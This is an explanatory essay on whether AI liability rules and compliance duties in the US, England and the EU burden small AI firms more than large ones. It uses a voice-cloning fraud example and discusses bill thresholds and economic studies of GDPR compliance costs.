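# Whether AI liability rules favour large firms over small ones

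## Who can be made to pay when AI is misused

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, whereas regulation requires a firm to take certain steps in advance, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Misuse is harm done by a person with a wrongful purpose, such as using an AI system to defraud someone or break into a network. That person is liable but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, and victims then seek payment from the companies that built and sold the system. The law treats malfunctions, in which a system goes wrong in ordinary use, quite differently.

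Some people argue that liability favours large AI companies, because they can spread their legal bills over hundreds of millions of users and a start-up cannot. On this view liability is a moat, a lasting cost that burdens new competitors more than established firms. Others answer that damages depend on the harm caused, so the company with the most users should expect the most claims. Both arguments depend on who is legally liable, which is still uncertain for much AI misuse.

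### Fault, danger and defect

Negligence is the usual basis for a claim between strangers. According to *AI liability*, a guide to English law by the law firm A&O Shearman, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused her a foreseeable loss. American law is much the same. A company that took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, however bad the outcome.

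Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm its activity caused even if it took every precaution. Courts have long applied this rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from technology, proposes applying it to the most powerful AI systems when they cause catastrophic harm.

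Product liability covers manufacturers and sellers of defective products. The defect may be a manufacturing error in one item, a flaw in the design, or a missing warning. Lawyers usually class this as strict liability, since the victim need not show that the maker was careless. The victim must still prove the defect, though, and in American design cases that often means showing that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design, which is close to proving negligence. It is also unsettled whether an AI model is a "product". In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a US court let a product liability claim go ahead against the developer of a chatbot, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) argues that developers still benefit from the uncertainty.

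Whichever route a victim takes, she has to prove causation. She must first pass the "but for" test by showing that the loss would not have happened but for what the defendant did. The next step matters more in misuse cases. If a third person's deliberate act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm, a court may decide that this act broke the chain of causation. The defendant then owes nothing, even if the victim has passed the "but for" test. However, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a digest of case law that US judges often follow, says that a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the front-door lock broken cannot escape liability just because a burglar committed the crime.

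### A cloned voice

Suppose a scammer phones a pensioner in her grandson's cloned voice and asks for $15,000 in bail money. She sends it and never gets it back. The scammer cloned the voice from a few seconds of online video, using a tool sold by a company of twelve people. That company built the tool on a speech model it rents from a large developer.

To win a case against the fraudster, she must prove that he knowingly lied to her, that he meant her to act on the lie, and that she did so and lost money. A bill before Congress, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would prohibit digital impersonation, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The White House has also asked for stronger enforcement against AI impersonation scams aimed at seniors (DLA Piper, 2026). If nobody can find the fraudster, neither a lawsuit nor these measures will get her money back.

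The toolmaker is easier to find. To win in negligence, she must first show that the company owed a duty of care to her, a stranger who never bought anything from it. She must then show that it was careless, perhaps because its tool let customers clone any voice without proof of the speaker's consent, when a check would have cost little. On causation, the company could answer that the fraudster could have used a rival's tool, so the loss might have happened anyway, and that in any case his crime came between the company's conduct and her loss. She would reply that impersonation is the obvious risk of an unguarded voice-cloning tool, which puts the company in the landlord's position.

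She faces a further hurdle because her loss is purely financial, with no injury to her or damage to her property. English and American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for such losses unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the claimant.

If a strict liability statute covered voice cloning, a fraud victim would not need to argue that the tool should have had consent checks, but she would still have to prove that it caused her loss. No such general statute exists, and a court is unlikely to treat a voice tool as abnormally dangerous, as it would dynamite. In product liability, she must show that the tool is a product and that it was defective, for instance because a version with a consent check was feasible and would have stopped the fraud. This claim is also harder to win because her loss is financial.

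Almost every step is harder against the model developer. It sold access to a speech model with many legitimate uses, such as audiobooks, dubbing and voices for people who have lost their own, and it may know nothing about the toolmaker's customers. To prove negligence, she needs evidence that the developer should have foreseen this use and failed to include a reasonable safeguard, such as a contract term requiring its clients to check consent. Two other parties' decisions also came between the model and her loss. In product liability, the developer resembles a component supplier, and American law generally does not hold the supplier of a sound component liable for defects in the finished product unless it played a substantial part in integrating the component. A strict liability rule would help her most against the developer, because any evidence of its carelessness is in training and testing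 records that she cannot see.

The defendant with the most money is the hardest to hold liable. The claimant has a better chance against the toolmaker, but it may have too little money to pay damages (lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof).

### Four kinds of firm

AI liability rules affect four kinds of firm, and "small" means something different for each. The toolmaker and the developer belong to two of these kinds.

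- Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the obvious cases. Statutes define the group by computing power, revenue or spending, so a small frontier developer is one that falls below whatever line the statute draws. It may still be a very valuable company.
- Smaller developers train, modify or release models without a frontier developer's revenue or assets. Small is relative here: a start-up with $50 million from investors is tiny next to Google and large next to most of its own customers.
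- Application builders sell products built on someone else's model, as the voice-cloning company does. A small one has few customers over whom to spread its legal costs and little bargaining power with the owner of the model.
- Deployers put AI to use in their own work or with their own customers. A dental practice with a booking chatbot is one, and so is a bank. Small has its everyday sense here. The EU, for example, counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

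One company can have several of these roles at once. OpenAI trains models and also sells ChatGPT, and an application builder that alters a model enough may legally become a developer. A company's place in the supply chain can matter as much as its size. A&O Shearman calls application builders a "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to their customers but unable to pass the loss on to a model supplier whose contract caps its liability.

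### Claims that are not about misuse

Much of the litigation around AI does not involve a third party who misused the system. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses two cases in which the AI malfunctioned. Air Canada refused to honour a discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. In June 2026 a German court ruled that Google is liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. In both cases the company itself had given the public the information, so there was no outside wrongdoer to blame.

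The largest AI settlement so far, the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay book authors, resolved a copyright claim over pirated copies of books. Privacy claims tend to concern what a company did with personal data. In both kinds of claim the company itself is the alleged wrongdoer, so the broken chain of causation, the point on which misuse claims are most likely to fail, does not come up. The settlement is therefore poor evidence of what a developer would owe the pensioner.

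### The United States

The United States has no general federal statute on AI liability, so most claims rest on state law. The Trump administration would rather use existing law than write new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both take this view, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc, 2026).

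On misuse, however, the White House had taken a different line in March. Its National Policy Framework recommended that states not penalise AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. It also warned Congress against open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. The two positions are consistent only if "what they build" excludes what a criminal does with it, in which case the pensioner would have little hope against the model developer. The framework is a set of recommendations, and its boundary is unclear. The difficulty is summed up in the title of Tran's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (2026). A state law requiring toolmakers to check consent would regulate design, but a company could still call it punishment for somebody else's fraud.

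Existing law may also have a gap where no human wrongdoer is involved. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own). If an agent did something that would be criminal for a person, current law could leave nobody liable, according to the law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes. Even where a person gave the instructions, Eastland found few precedents on how the developer and the user should divide the damages.

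Several bills would change this, but Congress has passed none of them. The one that comes closest to strict liability is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The pensioner is such a third party. But the draft targets harm caused by AI agents, and a tool that reads out a fraudster's script in someone else's voice may not count as one.

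The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is broader. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would also make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous or defective systems even if they took "all possible care", unless a substantial modification caused the harm. Victims and state attorneys general could sue, and the attorneys general could seek civil penalties as well as damages. The bill would count anyone who designs or substantially modifies a covered product as a developer, so the twelve-person toolmaker would face the same claims as the company whose model it rents. The official summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives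 for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists no exemption for small firms.

The bill treats deployers more leniently. A deployer takes on a developer's liability if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise the court must dismiss the deployer from the case, provided the developer is before the court and solvent. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed. It could then seek the money from the developer, but it would be unlikely to recover much from a bankrupt one. A dental practice aware of this provision would have a good reason to buy from OpenAI or Google instead of a start-up. That would give large developers an advantage, even though the rule, on its face, treats developers of every size alike. However, the bill would also make contract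 terms unenforceable where they unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which should help small firms further down the supply chain.

Other drafts overlap with it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of March 2026, includes negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. It would expressly cover financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), which would remove one of the pensioner's obstacles. A narrower bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him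 at odds with much of his party and with the White House. The prospects of these bills are therefore hard to judge.

### England

The best guide to who can be made to pay in England is a legal statement published on 7 July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It covers harm that nobody in the supply chain intended. The statement does not bind the courts, but according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

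The taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer knows that some buyers will stab people, but it is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a developer or deployer might still be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the company could and should have prevented the misuse. Legal IT Insider overstates the rule by leaving out these exceptions, as if a bad actor always broke the chain.

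According to the statement, the more general-purpose an AI is, the more extreme the circumstances must be before its maker is liable for somebody else's misuse. The taskforce reasons similarly about the duty of care. It thinks a developer of general-purpose models is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, but the developer of a narrowly targeted application may well owe one. Very large companies make most general-purpose models, while small companies often make narrow tools. The rule can therefore favour large firms, although nobody designed it to. For example, a voice-cloning app does one thing and its criminal use is easy to predict, so the twelve-person company that makes it is more exposed than the developer of the underlying model.

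A&O Shearman doubt that the knife comparison is as strong as the taskforce suggests, because misusing an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misusing a knife. They point to *Begum v. Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty of care after selling a ship for scrap, knowing that workers in Bangladesh would probably break it up in dangerous conditions. They still expect successful claims against general-purpose developers to be very rare, partly because established developers could use their extensive safeguards to show that they took reasonable care. A small toolmaker with fewer safeguards would find that harder to show.

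By contrast, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that when an AI system causes harm by acting on its own, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A frontier developer that sells agents may therefore face more legal risk from what those agents do on their own than from its customers' crimes.

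Product liability law gives the pensioner little extra help. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and then only for death, personal injury or damage to private property. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing how product liability law should treat software.

### The European Union

The European Commission planned two directives, EU laws that each member state must write into its own national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system produced. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. All 27 member states must still write the other, a revised Product Liability Directive, into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December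 2026, a date that a recent correction to the text settled, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). AI products change often, so many could soon come under the new rules.

The EU's Product Liability Directive expressly counts software and AI as products, and makes manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new help for claimants, including access to the company's evidence and presumptions of defect or causation that the company must rebut. The directive is tougher on manufacturers than the English statement in cases of misuse, because when a defect and a third party's act together cause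 damage, the third party's role does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. A larger manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can also agree by contract not to recover from that firm the damages it pays.

The pensioner could not recover her $15,000 under the directive, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. She would have to bring a fault-based claim under national law. The withdrawn directive would have made such claims easier.

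National laws will differ somewhat, although member states may be stricter or more lenient only where the directive says so. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the draft laws differed on how much companies must disclose and on the development risk defence, which excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. Baird (2026) reported that by September most states were keeping close to the directive's text and some had yet to act. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland must adopt the directive by the same date, so a software company selling across the United Kingdom will face two product liability regimes.

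### What counts as favouring large firms

A rule can be expensive for every firm without favouring large ones. A fixed cost does favour them, because they can spread it over more customers. If a rule requires a legal review that costs $200,000 whatever the firm's size, a toolmaker with 1,000 customers pays $200 per customer and a developer with ten million pays two cents. Expected damages per customer, however, are the same for both firms if their customers cause harm at the same rate and courts treat the firms alike. The English statement and the AI LEAD Act suggest that courts and statutes may not treat them alike, because liability depends so much on a firm's position in the chain.

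Even with a higher cost per customer, the toolmaker might stay in business by raising its prices, finding an insurer, or ignoring a liability it could never pay. The test for any rule is therefore whether it raises a small firm's cost per unit of business more than a large firm's and, if it does, whether the difference keeps small firms out of the market.

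## Compliance costs and the rules that exempt small firms

The usual argument that AI rules protect large companies is about fixed costs. A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells, like a lawyer's fee for explaining a new statute. If F is the fixed cost of obeying a rule, Q is the number of units the firm sells and v is the extra compliance cost of each unit, then:

cost per unit = F / Q + v

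As a firm's output grows, its fixed compliance cost per unit shrinks towards zero, while its variable compliance cost per unit stays the same. Suppose a law requires every AI company to pay for a $1 million safety audit. The audit would cost 20% of annual revenue for a start-up that earns $5 million a year, and 0.002% for a company that earns $50 billion.

Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, uses this argument against Colorado's AI Act, which at the time required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Lyons expects large companies to absorb the cost of testing and auditing, which start-ups and non-profits generally cannot afford. The act excused some deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its main paperwork duties, which weakens the example. Lyons also recommends leaving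 AI harms to the general law on negligence, fraud and discrimination, and so objects to special duties for AI rather than to liability itself.

Expected damages belong in v because they grow with the number of customers. If one customer in 10,000 uses a voice-cloning tool to steal $15,000, and the courts make the toolmaker pay for the loss, expected damages are $1.50 per customer.

Liability brings some fixed costs, such as part of the cost of defending lawsuits. Precautions can also be a fixed cost, since a consent check might cost $200,000 to build however many people use the tool. Negligence law can spare small firms some of this cost, because American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand put as a formula in 1947. With 1,000 customers the expected harm is $1,500, so a firm would not need a $200,000 check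 to pass the test. With ten million customers the expected harm is $15 million, and a toolmaker that skipped the check would look careless. By contrast, a regulation requiring consent checks would apply to both firms. However, courts rarely calculate negligence this precisely, and a small firm cannot be sure in advance that a judge will excuse it for skipping the check.

For fixed costs to protect large firms, four things must be true:

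1. The rule applies to small firms.
2. The cost of obeying it does not shrink along with the firm.
3. That cost is large beside the other costs of entering the market.
4. Small firms cannot buy compliance cheaply from somebody else.

If any of these is false, the rule may still be a bad one, but it gives large firms little protection from small ones.

### Whom the rules cover

American laws on the most powerful AI models mostly exempt small firms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Its text is in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year,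 including its affiliates' revenue.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, listing details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The more expensive duties fall only on large frontier developers. They must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly report to the state on the risks of using their models internally. If these duties cost $5 million a year, the smallest company subject to them would spend 1% of its revenue. The legislature said in the act that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

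New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now has the same two thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A 2026 amendment brought the act closer to California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would apply only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, who would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with more than $500 million would also have to publish a risk plan and be audited at least twice a year by a licensed outside organisation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). The transparency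 and audit rules and the ban on state laws about developing AI models would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

In July the same two representatives and others introduced part of this draft as the FRONTIER Act. It has three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue.
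- A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a risk plan and pay for an annual audit.
- A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessments. About five companies are this large.

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's prospects are uncertain. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

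Some rules have no size threshold. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train a model. It applies to start-ups, open-source developers and frontier developers alike, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. AB 2013 therefore meets the first condition of the fixed-cost argument. It less clearly meets the third condition, because a high-level summary of training data should cost far less than an audit.

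The table compares the American rules.

| Rule | Status | Who is covered | Where heavier duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Law | Developers above 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law from January 2027 | Developers above 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers above $50 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
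| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers above 10^26 operations | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending |
| AB 2013 (California) | Law | Developers of any size | No higher tier |
| Negligence and product liability | Law | Firms of any size | No higher tier |

The last row matters most for misuse. The voice-cloning company with twelve employees is far below every threshold in the table, so it does not have to give California a risk plan or incident reports, but the pensioner can still sue it. The Great American AI Act would displace AB 2013, partly to spare start-ups, but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan confirms that it would keep common-law claims, including product liability. In the United States, the size thresholds therefore mostly spare small firms paperwork without changing their liability.

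The EU's AI Act more often lightens duties for small firms than removes them. Small and medium-sized companies may file simpler technical documents. For most violations, the act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower for smaller companies and whichever is higher for large ones. The AI Omnibus, which amended the act in 2026, extends much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which are companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

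Europe's Product Liability Directive has no such tiers. A small software maker is liable to an injured person on the same terms as a large one. For example, if a defect in speech software from a twelve-person firm causes a care robot to injure a patient, the patient can claim the full amount from the robot's manufacturer, which could normally recover some or all of it from the software firm. The directive's one concession is that the two companies can agree in advance to waive this recovery if the software firm was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market.

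The waiver moves the loss to the manufacturer, which can spread it over more customers. But the patient did not sign the contract, so she can still sue the software firm directly. The manufacturer may also refuse the waiver, or may pay less for the software in return. And the waiver cannot help a firm that sells its software directly to the public.

### What happens near the thresholds

A threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it. A frontier developer with revenue of $499 million would take on California's heavier duties by earning another $2 million. If those duties cost $5 million a year, it would do better to turn the business away. This matters only to a firm that expects to stop growing near the threshold, since one that expects to double its revenue would gain far more by crossing it. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the duties by moving its models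 into a small subsidiary, but it also denies the exemption to a start-up that a large company controls, however few customers the start-up has.

A bigger problem is that revenue is a poor measure of a firm's resources. An AI company can raise billions of dollars before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no product when investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025. Under the Great American AI Act draft, such a company could train a frontier model and have no obligations, because its revenue would be below $50 million. California would require transparency and incident reports from it but no risk plan. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by having no revenue test in its lowest tier. But its middle tier applies only to companies that meet both revenue and spending thresholds, so a company that spent billions and sold nothing would still avoid the audit.

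Computing power has become a poor measure too. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that, by the company's own figures, most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California requires a published report for each frontier model, but a model trained with less computing power than that does not count as one, even if it is among the most capable in the world and comes from one of the richest AI companies. An exemption meant for small companies behind the frontier can therefore also benefit large companies that lead the field.

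A start-up that matched a leading model with less computing power would also benefit, because it would have no obligations under California's SB 53 and could spend what it saved on compliance on its product. The legislature anticipated something like this, and stated in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027.

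The computing threshold may also cover firms that legislators meant to exempt. As chips improve, 10^26 operations will cost less, and more small firms will be able to afford them. New York's act originally avoided this by covering only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The final version has no such test. Firms that cross the threshold on a small budget would still owe only the lighter duties, which should not cost much.

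### Firms that modify other companies' models

Few small firms train a large model from scratch. Many fine-tune an existing model, training it further on their own data, for example to answer legal questions or imitate a certain voice. Whether this legally makes them developers can matter more than their size.

SB 53 probably exempts start-ups that only fine-tune an existing frontier model. The act defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, the amount of computing power needed to train a frontier model, and a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning doesn't meet that definition. The act could be read more broadly because it counts the computing power of the original training together with that of any later fine-tuning. AB 2013 is stricter, since it covers companies that substantially modify a system for public use, and fine-tuning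 can count as such a modification.

In the EU, a firm's duties under the AI Act depend largely on whether it is a "provider", which carries most of them, or a "deployer", which has far fewer. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) identifies six ways a deployer can become a provider, sometimes without noticing. A company that only writes prompts for a standard model usually remains a deployer, but it can become a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. If a dental practice used ChatGPT to do a first screening of job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk AI system, even if a person checked every result. The practice would then have duties written for software companies, though the AI Omnibus has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

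The act is least clear about fine-tuning general-purpose models. One of its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification itself. Hacker and Holweg think this means the modifier can become a provider. Otherwise, they argue, a company could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result, because the original developer did not do the fine-tuning and the company that did would be only a deployer. They accept that only the EU's highest court can settle the question.

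The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Hardly any small firm would use that much. Hacker and Holweg would combine a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. Their test is better suited to addressing misuse, because a firm can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power, but it would also cover more small firms and give them less certainty. A start-up can quickly measure its computing use, but it may need a lawyer and an engineer to judge whether it has increased a risk.

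Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. They want the directive's threshold to match the AI Act's, so that a firm becomes a manufacturer and a provider at the same moment. They would simplify the paperwork for smaller firms but leave their liability intact. If courts do not align the thresholds, a small firm could fall below the one for the AI Act's duties and still be liable as if it had made the product. The AI LEAD Act would have a similar effect in the United States, since it treats anyone who substantially modifies a covered product as a developer.

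### Whether the cost shrinks with the firm

Compliance costs are rarely as fixed as the $1 million audit, because a company with more products, staff and countries usually has more to check. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites surveys in which complying with the EU's privacy law cost small to medium-sized businesses $1.7 million and large ones $70 million, about 40 times as much. The amount large firms paid could still be a much smaller share of their revenue.

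The best evidence on how much firms spend on compliance covers American regulation in general. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2024) worked out how much of each occupation's work involved regulation, then combined this with wage data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. The average firm spent between 1.3% and 3.3% of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

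The smallest firms spend the smallest share on compliance, though they would spend the largest if all compliance costs were fixed and every rule applied to every firm. The share rises until a firm has about 500 employees and then falls. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang), in its published journal version as well as the earlier one, reports that the share at the peak is 47% higher than among the smallest firms and 18% higher than among the largest. The largest firms therefore spend a share about 25% higher than the smallest do.

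The pattern seems to have two causes. Firms with more than 500 employees save money by handing compliance to specialists, as expected from the fixed-cost argument, while exemptions spare smaller firms many requirements. Trebbi and colleagues found that softer enforcement against small firms did not explain the pattern.

This is good evidence that exemptions work, but weaker evidence about rules without exemptions. The figures leave out the cost of learning the rules and setting up a system, which Trebbi and colleagues say may be a substantial barrier. They also leave out fees for outside lawyers and accountants, whom small firms may rely on most. The data also can't include start-ups that never opened because of a rule.

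The study suggests that mid-sized firms are most at risk from compliance costs. An AI company with 500 employees may be too large to qualify for an exemption but too small to run a compliance department efficiently. The EU's relief for companies with up to 750 employees is aimed at this group. California's revenue threshold would also protect many such companies, though not those with very high revenue, which is quite possible for an AI company of this size.

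### Whether the cost keeps firms out

A cost can burden small firms more than large ones without stopping any of them from doing business. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is the most useful comparison because it covers firms of nearly every size and economists have studied it closely. Its maximum fine can be harsh on small firms. The limit is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger, so a company with annual revenue of €5 million could in theory be fined four times that amount.

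*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the rate of new entry by 47%. The apps that left tended to have few users, so losing them may not have mattered much. The fall in entry matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as entry overall.

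The same team surveyed 650 German app developers. About 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These figures may understate the effect, since developers who had left the business could not answer.

However, the GDPR applied to apps all over the world that handled Europeans' data, so Janßen and colleagues had hardly any unaffected apps to compare with. They respond that entry also halved in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is unlikely to be the cause. That comparison covers only apps entering the market, so it is weaker evidence about why a third of apps disappeared. The GDPR also reduced revenue, with 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reporting a fall. A duty to file reports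 on an AI model would raise costs without taking away a firm's source of income, so its effect on entry should be smaller.

Evidence on market concentration is more mixed. *Privacy and Market Concentration* tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, and companies owned by Facebook and Google gained share. By the end of 2018 the overall increase had disappeared, but it persisted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

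In this case, the large suppliers gained because their customers stayed with them, which is a separate advantage from being able to spread a fixed cost over more sales. A business that fears being sued over AI might likewise choose OpenAI over a start-up, even if both had the same compliance costs. Exempting small firms would not remove that preference, and could strengthen it if customers trusted the regulated company more.

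Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller effect on established firms. They compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider between 2015 and 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than similar American ones. Demirer and colleagues estimated from the firms' behaviour that the law had raised the cost of using data by about 22%, with smaller increases for larger firms. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, with software firms at the top of that range. The study leaves out multinational companies. It measures only costs that vary with the amount of data a firm uses, so it cannot show how many people the fixed costs deterred from starting a business.

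Both results can be true, because many apps earn almost nothing and a small extra cost makes them not worth running. Which result is the better guide to AI depends on the firm. A developer that spends $50 million training a model will not abandon it over a $1 million audit. For an application builder with three employees and a rented model, the same audit could cost more than all its other expenses combined. A fixed duty with no threshold therefore most endangers application builders and deployers that want to try AI on a small scale.

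The best-known compliance figures from an AI start-up are those of PerceptIn, a Californian company that makes small self-driving vehicles. *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, published in Kennedy School Review, reports them from first-hand experience with the company. PerceptIn spent an average of $344,000 per project on compliance, compared with about $150,000 on research and development. For a pilot in a European city, it budgeted 20 days of one person's work and $10,000 for dealing with regulators, but needed 400 days and $200,000 because it had to prepare for 40 different risk scenarios. In China, it spent $25,000 a month on simulated tests because there was no official testing standard.

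These are serious sums for a start-up, but they come from one company and nobody independent has checked them. They include $500,000 in Japan for publicity and other preparations to win over officials, which might count as marketing rather than compliance. They also concern vehicles on public roads, which a company needs permission to operate. Most software needs no such permit, and liability rules cost a firm nothing in advance unless it chooses to prepare for them.

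Kennedy School Review also offers a simulation in which a start-up's fixed compliance costs triple. The start-up's operating margin falls from 13% to minus 7%, while a large technology company's margin barely changes. For tripled costs to lower the margin by 20 percentage points, the start-up must already have been spending 10% of its revenue on fixed compliance costs. The simulation illustrates the formula well but does not show that real AI companies spend that much of their revenue on compliance.

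### Several sets of rules, and help in following them

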